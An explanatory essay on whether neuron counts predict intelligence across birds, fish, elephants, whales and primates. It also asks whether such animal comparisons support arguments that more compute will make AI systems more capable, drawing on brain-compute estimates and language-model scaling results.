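Chimpanzees have five to six times as many neurons in the cortex as ravens have in the pallium. If ravens are as capable as great apes, neuron number predicts ability poorly across the two groups, even though Herculano-Houzel uses clever birds as evidence that it predicts ability. Güntürkün and colleagues accept that birds' densely packed neurons reduce apes' lead in neuron number but don't eliminate it.

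An alternative explanation is that the battery can't distinguish between these species. Pika and colleagues mention that long-tailed macaques did about as well on it as chimpanzees, except in spatial understanding and tool use. These monkeys have only about 0.8 billion cortical neurons. The ravens' scores can therefore place them in the same broad range as monkeys and apes, but can't show that they equal apes in particular.

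Scores also depend heavily on how the animals live and who tests them. Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the battery to four parrot species, including grey parrots and two kinds of macaw, and the birds performed at chance on almost every task, though parrots have done well in many other experiments. Pika and colleagues point out that the two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, while the parrots worked with 14 people who had not raised them. The ravens' success is therefore stronger evidence about birds' abilities than the parrots' failure.

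Pigeons have only about 72 million pallial neurons, roughly a seventeenth of a raven's count. A review by Onur Güntürkün's team, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Intelligence Research*, compared published results for apes, corvids (the crow family) and pigeons in five areas. Pigeons matched the others in short-term memory, abstract number and orthographic processing (telling correctly spelled words from misspelled ones). They did worse at recognizing themselves in a mirror and understanding that a hidden object still exists.

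Even where pigeons reached the same level, they took much longer to learn the task. They also need more examples to learn an abstract rule and are worse at applying it to new material. Güntürkün's team suggests that extra neurons make learning faster and more flexible, which would explain why pass-or-fail results are so weakly linked to neuron number. The team argues that researchers should also record how long an animal takes to learn. But this suggestion changes what the theory predicts, so researchers would need to test the revised theory on data they did not use to form it.

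### Tool use in fish

Some fish do things that people once associated with large brains. Wrasses, a family of reef fish, carry shellfish in their mouths to a suitable rock or coral and slam them against it until they break. Some captive wrasses break up large food pellets in a similar way, so the behavior is at least partly flexible.

*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) reports brain cell counts for 11 fish species. The two tool-using wrasses averaged 117 million and 185 million cells, including cells that are not neurons. The squirrel monkey has more than ten times as many neurons as either wrasse has brain cells. If simple tool use requires so few cells, it is weaker evidence of high intelligence than the raters in McCaslin's survey assumed. Breaking a shell on a rock may demand much less than the tool use of macaws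 and squirrel monkeys, which is a reason to compare the behaviors in detail instead of recording only whether a species uses tools.

Among the fish, the number of brain cells matched tool use reasonably well. The two tool users had more brain cells than any of the other nine species, although the trout was close behind with 101 million. The wrasses differed more clearly in their wiring. Their telencephalon made up 24 percent of brain mass, compared with 15 percent in other fish, but it did not hold a significantly larger share of the brain's cells. The extra mass was largely fibers, including thick tracts between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a structure that mammals and birds lack. The team found no such tracts in trout or zebrafish. But cichlids also have them, and nobody has reported tool use in cichlids, so the tracts alone can't explain it.

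### Counting only associative neurons

One proposed fix is to count only associative neurons, which lie in areas that combine information instead of handling one sense or movement. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues tested this idea in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022), comparing three corvids (the carrion crow, hooded crow and rook) with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. They divided the telencephalon of four birds from each species into six parts and counted the neurons in each part. Two, the mesopallium and the nidopallium, are mainly associative.

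The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any living bird but no reputation for cleverness. Its pallium had 208 million neurons in one hemisphere, compared with 302 to 409 million in the corvids, but only the rook's difference from the ostrich was statistically reliable. In the two associative areas combined, the ostrich had 124 million neurons and the corvids had 238 to 330 million, about two to three times as many. Counting associative neurons therefore separates corvids from ostriches better than counting all pallial neurons.

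Counting only associative neurons instead of all pallial neurons makes little difference for birds other than ostriches. Associative areas hold about 80 percent of the pallial neurons in corvids, 78 percent in pigeons and 74 percent in chickens, but only 60 percent in ostriches. Pigeons and chickens have few associative neurons because they have few pallial neurons, so either count gives the same ranking. The case for counting only associative neurons therefore rests on ostriches, whose cognitive abilities researchers have hardly tested. Ströckens and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, did not measure cognition.

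Güntürkün and colleagues use counts of associative neurons to explain how corvids could rival apes. A corvid has about 480 to 660 million of these neurons across both hemispheres. In primates, the prefrontal cortex, an associative region used in planning, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons. That would be roughly 590 million in a chimpanzee if its cortex has 7.4 billion. The chimpanzee figure falls within the corvid range, but it includes only some of the chimpanzee's associative neurons, while the corvid figure includes nearly all of the bird's. Güntürkün's team admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair." A full count would put the chimpanzee well ahead.

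The same team lists three other features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately: an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the signaling chemical dopamine to associative areas, and flexible activity that holds information in working memory. If complex cognition requires these features, neuron counts can predict ability only among animals that have them.

### Connections and the abilities of single neurons

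*Bird brains* suggests that birds' small, tightly packed neurons also make communication between neurons easier and processing faster. If so, a bird could do more than a monkey with the same number of neurons. But the evidence on neuron density from quantity tests and bird innovations is mixed.

Other differences could favor mammals. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* states that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that send long fibers across the mammalian cortex, and would therefore need more neurons to perform the same computations. But AI Impacts, citing a 2017 review, states that pyramidal cells are common in the bird pallium. The disagreement may partly depend on how neurons are classified. Colquitt and colleagues found excitatory neurons in songbirds that resemble cortical neurons in the genes tied to their activity, but resemble neurons from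 a different part of the mammalian pallium in the genes that direct development.

Bird neurons also appear to use less energy than mammalian neurons. Researchers have found that a pigeon's neurons use only a third as much, although McCaslin had expected bird neurons to use about the same amount. This helps explain how a small bird can sustain so many neurons. It might also mean that each neuron processes less information, in which case equal counts would not imply equal processing capacity.

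Neurons also differ in capacity among mammals. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2024), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained artificial neural networks to imitate detailed computer models of rat and human neurons. They judged a neuron's response to incoming signals to be more complex if it was harder to imitate. Human neurons were more complex, mainly because they have larger and differently branched dendrites, the extensions that receive signals, and synapses that respond less proportionally to their input. A human brain may therefore benefit from more complex neurons as well as from more of them, and anyone comparing only neuron counts would attribute the whole advantage to number. The study compared only rats and humans, so how a parrot's neurons compare with a monkey's remains unknown.

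## From animal brains to computing power

Some writers on artificial intelligence use animal neuron counts to predict what machines will be able to do. They reason from brains to compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, in total or per second. The argument runs as follows:

1. Species with more neurons in the cortex or pallium are more intelligent.
2. This holds across brain designs, so number matters more than arrangement.
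3. Neurons correspond to a machine's compute, or to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training.
4. More compute should therefore make machines more intelligent.

The animal studies support only the first two claims, and only loosely, because the correlation is noisy and the comparison of birds with primates is coarse. The conclusion about machines also requires neurons and compute to be alike in the relevant ways.

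### Who makes the argument

McCaslin cautiously concluded from comparing parrots and monkeys that evolution seems to have gained a lot from simply adding neurons, rather than from perfecting the design of brains. If primates had far outperformed birds with as many neurons, good designs would seem rare. AI Impacts reasoned, more speculatively, that similar performance would suggest working designs are fairly easy to find once a brain has enough neurons and energy.

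Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote in *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) that if machines ever do the same thing as animal brains, their abilities may grow "linearly-ish" with computing power, which increases tenfold every 5 to 12 years. The animal data can't support "linearly," because no scale exists on which one species is twice as intelligent as another. Some studies, including the one on comparing quantities, use the logarithm of neuron number, which assumes that each doubling of neurons brings the same gain. On that assumption, ten times as many neurons would bring only 3.3 times the gain from one doubling.

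Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether human-level intelligence is so hard to evolve that its appearance on Earth was a fluke. The existence of humans can't settle this, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved, however rare it is. They therefore looked at animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants evolved similar abilities separately. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities doesn't take extraordinary luck.

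Shulman and Bostrom also argue that if evolution had to get through several extremely unlikely steps before Earth became uninhabitable, those steps should be spread widely over Earth's history. At most one is likely to fall within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. But they allow that a crow's or octopus's brain may use methods that would not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat people at chess without being easy to adapt to anything else. They conclude that intelligence is probably not extremely hard to evolve, which is a weaker claim than that adding neurons is enough.

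At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass, in a talk transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. Mammals fall close to a straight line, as do nonhuman primates, but humans' extinct relatives follow a steeper one. Sutskever took this as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling. According to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, Sutskever was suggesting that AI might similarly need new approaches to scaling.

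The graph is weak evidence about intelligence because it shows brain and body mass, not neurons or ability. A steeper line means only that brains grew faster relative to bodies. According to Herculano-Houzel's counts, the whole human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, so the graph is not evidence that human ancestors evolved a new kind of brain tissue.

### Neurons, connections and parameters

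Sutskever's talk also explained why someone might equate brains with artificial neural networks. Biological neurons are slow, so a brain can carry out only a few sequential steps in a tenth of a second. If an artificial neuron is "kind of sort of" like a biological one, a network with ten layers could copy the brain's connections and do anything a person can do in that time. This argument does not show that training would find such a network, only that one exists, and individual biological neurons may do much more than artificial ones.

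Alexander's later essay, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, asks why extra neurons should help with a puzzle that requires little stored knowledge. One possible answer is that a brain has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. With more neurons, the concepts overlap and interfere less. A friend of Alexander's compares this to drawing a curve with straight segments, where using more segments gives a closer fit. The explanation could apply to both brains and machines, but Alexander offers it as speculation.

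The essay treats a model's neurons and its parameters as related quantities, but they grow at different rates. Most parameters are connection strengths, so they correspond more closely to synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each of 1,000 artificial neurons connects to each of 1,000 others, the network has a million connections. Doubling both groups gives it four million. A species with twice as many neurons might have twice as many synapses, or four times as many, depending on how its neurons connect.

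Speed also matters. In a 2021 online discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman pointed out that signals take longer to cross a large brain with widely spaced neurons, so a bird or primate could complete more rounds of processing per second than an elephant or whale with the same number of neurons. A review by Dicke and Roth, which Alexander quotes in the first essay, found that intelligence in mammals best fits a combination of cortical neuron number, packing density, distance between neurons and signal speed. That combination is closer to compute than a neuron count is, but it gives researchers more ways to fit the ranking they expect.

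### The elephant test

An African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons and a human's has 86 billion, so if every neuron contributed equal compute, the elephant would have three times as much. But the elephant's cortex has 5.6 billion neurons and the human's has about 16 billion, which puts the human ahead by almost the same factor. The relation between neurons and intelligence holds for a chosen part of the brain, such as the cortex, but the elephant is a counterexample to any version based on the whole brain.

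Herculano-Houzel's reply is that the elephant's extra neurons, nearly all in the cerebellum, do other work, such as controlling the trunk. There is some independent reason to count them for less. AI Impacts reports that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses roughly ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. But if each cortical neuron counts as ten cerebellar ones, the elephant still comes out about 30 percent ahead:

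H: 16.3 × 10 + 69 = 232

Elephant: 5.6 × 10 + 251 = 307

Humans rank first only if a cortical neuron counts for at least 17 cerebellar neurons. Weighting neurons by their connections easily exceeds that ratio, because a cortical neuron has 1,000 or more synapses, while the tiny granule cells that make up most of the cerebellum have only about five inputs each. This is a reason to discount the cerebellum that doesn't assume humans are cleverer. However, the resulting ranking is based on the assumption that human and elephant cortical neurons have similar numbers of synapses. If the elephant's larger neurons had nearly three times as many, the human lead would disappear.

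Herculano-Houzel settled on the number of neurons in the cortex as the limit on cognitive ability after seeing the elephant's count, although she had already expected humans to have the most cortical neurons. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Muehlhauser quotes her adding the condition that the cerebellum has enough neurons to support the cortex.

Leaving out the cerebellum was a choice made after the fact, but later evidence supports it. Researchers already favored the cortex or pallium when they compared neuron counts with innovation in wild birds, and the pallial count predicted innovation better than the cerebellar count did. This doesn't help the argument about machines much, because someone who knows only a computer's total compute doesn't know how much of it goes to the equivalent of controlling an elephant's trunk.

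### Converting brains into operations per second

To compare brains with computers directly, researchers estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain's performance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives most weight to a method that starts from the brain's signaling:

operations per second = synapses × average signals per second × operations per signal

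The human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire on average 0.1 to 1 times per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal at a synapse, reproducing all the signals would take 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a 10,000-fold range.

Other methods widen the range of estimates. One starts with the compute needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists an estimate by Eric Drexler, based on comparing AI systems with the brain on narrow tasks, and three by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain at increasing levels of detail.

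| Method | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Comparison with narrow AI tasks | Below 10^15 |
| Emulating the brain in detail | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 |

These figures partly measure different things, since a machine might match a brain's abilities without copying its workings. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match those abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could perform about 10^14 operations per second. But Carlsmith stresses that computing power is useless without the right software, and that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it.

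This conversion is too uncertain to be much use for comparing species. Humans have around three times as many cortical neurons as elephants, but the signaling estimate alone is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Using the same conversion for every species would only hide the problem, because it would assume that all neurons have similar connections and firing rates.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its cortex has well over twice as many neurons. The gap in achievement seems far larger, since only humans have writing, science and cities. People who expect great gains from more compute can cite this as a case where a modest increase in scale had enormous effects.

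Shulman set out this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. A larger brain resembles a larger model, and a longer childhood resembles more training, so humans use more compute in both ways. A brain that did three times as much processing per second and spent twice as long learning would use six times as much compute in childhood. Shulman also argued that language and technology made a larger brain more useful, because a child surrounded by knowledgeable adults can learn more useful things per minute.

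Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sees a sharper break between chimpanzees and humans. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the dispute in the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky thinks a general reasoning ability appeared there without intermediate stages, while Paul Christiano thinks minds gradually acquired more general methods. If Yudkowsky is right, a trend fitted to parrots, monkeys and apes would not have predicted human intelligence, and it would be a poor guide to machines that can reason generally.

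Culture could also explain the gap without steep returns to brain size. Shulman notes that wild primates invent techniques and copy them from each other, but they don't actively teach, and they easily lose what they have learned. Human groups can lose knowledge too. Tasmania's small, isolated population gave up some fishing techniques, while technology seems to have advanced faster in larger, connected populations.

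How much knowledge a group accumulates depends heavily on how much it retains. Suppose a group invents one technique per generation and forgets half of what it knows. Its stock levels off at two techniques, because it then loses one for each one it gains. If it forgets only 1 percent per generation, the stock grows to 100. The second group is no more inventive, but it ends up with 50 times as many techniques. A small improvement in language or teaching could therefore produce a large difference in achievement.

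Comparisons among living people also suggest that larger brains bring modest gains in ability. Shulman cites a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and says brain size varies by about 10 percent around the average. Doubling brain size would increase it by roughly eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 implies a gain of two standard deviations in ability. Tripling it implies a gain of about three. That is a large difference, but hardly enough to separate a species with science from one without. The calculation is only a rough check, because it extrapolates far beyond the range of human brain sizes and treats a correlation as a cause.

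The two explanations can both be partly right, because a larger brain may have made language and teaching possible. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire much of the knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years. If culture explains most of the human advantage, tripling a model's size would not necessarily produce a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human.

### The killer whale proposal

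In late 2024, contributors to an online forum applied the neuron-count thesis to orcas. They started from an estimate of 43 billion cortical neurons, about twice the 21 billion estimated for humans by the same kind of count. One contributor asked whether orcas might outperform people at solving scientific problems if they were educated from childhood and could use computers through brain implants. The same contributor proposed inventing a language and teaching it to orcas, using pictures to explain the words.

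Another contributor used the correlation between brain size and ability among humans to estimate that doubling brain size adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. The contributor then subtracted four standard deviations because orcas probably lack many of the other changes that make humans good at research, such as those that support language. The resulting estimate put orcas 2.8 standard deviations below the human average, with about a 2 percent chance that they exceed humans by more than two. The proposer objected that a pattern among individuals may not apply between species, but later concluded that orcas are very probably not smarter than the smartest humans.

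The 2025 recount of the minke whale's neurons weakens the proposal further. The rule it supports predicts 4.7 billion cortical neurons for an orca, fewer than a chimpanzee has. With that figure, the critic's formula gives a disadvantage of about 2.1 standard deviations instead of an advantage of 1.2. But nobody has yet recounted an orca's neurons, so the lower figure is still a prediction.

The proposal also depends on both the high count and the neuron-count thesis being true, but high neuron counts in whales are one of the main reasons to doubt the thesis.

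### Evidence from machines

Enlarging a brain has different drawbacks from adding compute to a machine. If half of a species' young die every three months, only one in 1,024 survives for 30 months, so few would live to benefit from a long childhood. Shulman, a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, contrasts this with AI training, where the cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount added. Most animals may have small brains because the drawbacks of larger ones outweighed the benefits, not because extra neurons would have failed to help. This removes one objection to scaling machines, but it doesn't show how much scaling would improve them.

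The estimates in operations per second also describe running a brain, not training one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself to master the board game Go. People learn from far fewer examples, partly because evolution has already shaped their brains, so a machine with as much computing power as a brain would not necessarily be as capable.

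Researchers can also change an AI model's size while keeping other things fixed, which they cannot do with animals. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' prediction error fell by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. This supports the claim that more compute helps, but with strongly diminishing returns on that measure. It does not establish how a given drop in error translates into useful abilities. Shulman points out that scaling repeatedly overcame supposedly fundamental limits, such as models' inability to work out what a pronoun refers to when that takes common sense.

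A model's performance also depends on how much data it is trained on. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, using about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and performed better. Ranking the two models by parameter count alone, as one might rank species by neuron count, would have wrongly put Gopher first.

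DeepMind's result implies roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for each parameter. A model with one parameter for each synapse in the human brain, or 10^14 by a low estimate, would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. Reading that many words at 250 a minute without a break would take about 15 million years. Shulman infers that animals are severely undertrained by the standards of AI, although their brains learn more efficiently than the models of 2023. Differences between species could therefore depend on learning time and efficiency as well as on the number of neurons.

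In a 2024 talk, Sutskever identified data as the limit on this kind of scaling, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He said possible ways forward included AI-generated training data and using more compute while a model answers, as OpenAI's o1 did. Models improved rapidly through 2025 and 2026, but developers were changing algorithms, training data and the compute used for each answer along with model size. That progress is much more direct evidence about machines than any animal comparison, but it does not show how much of the gain came from compute.
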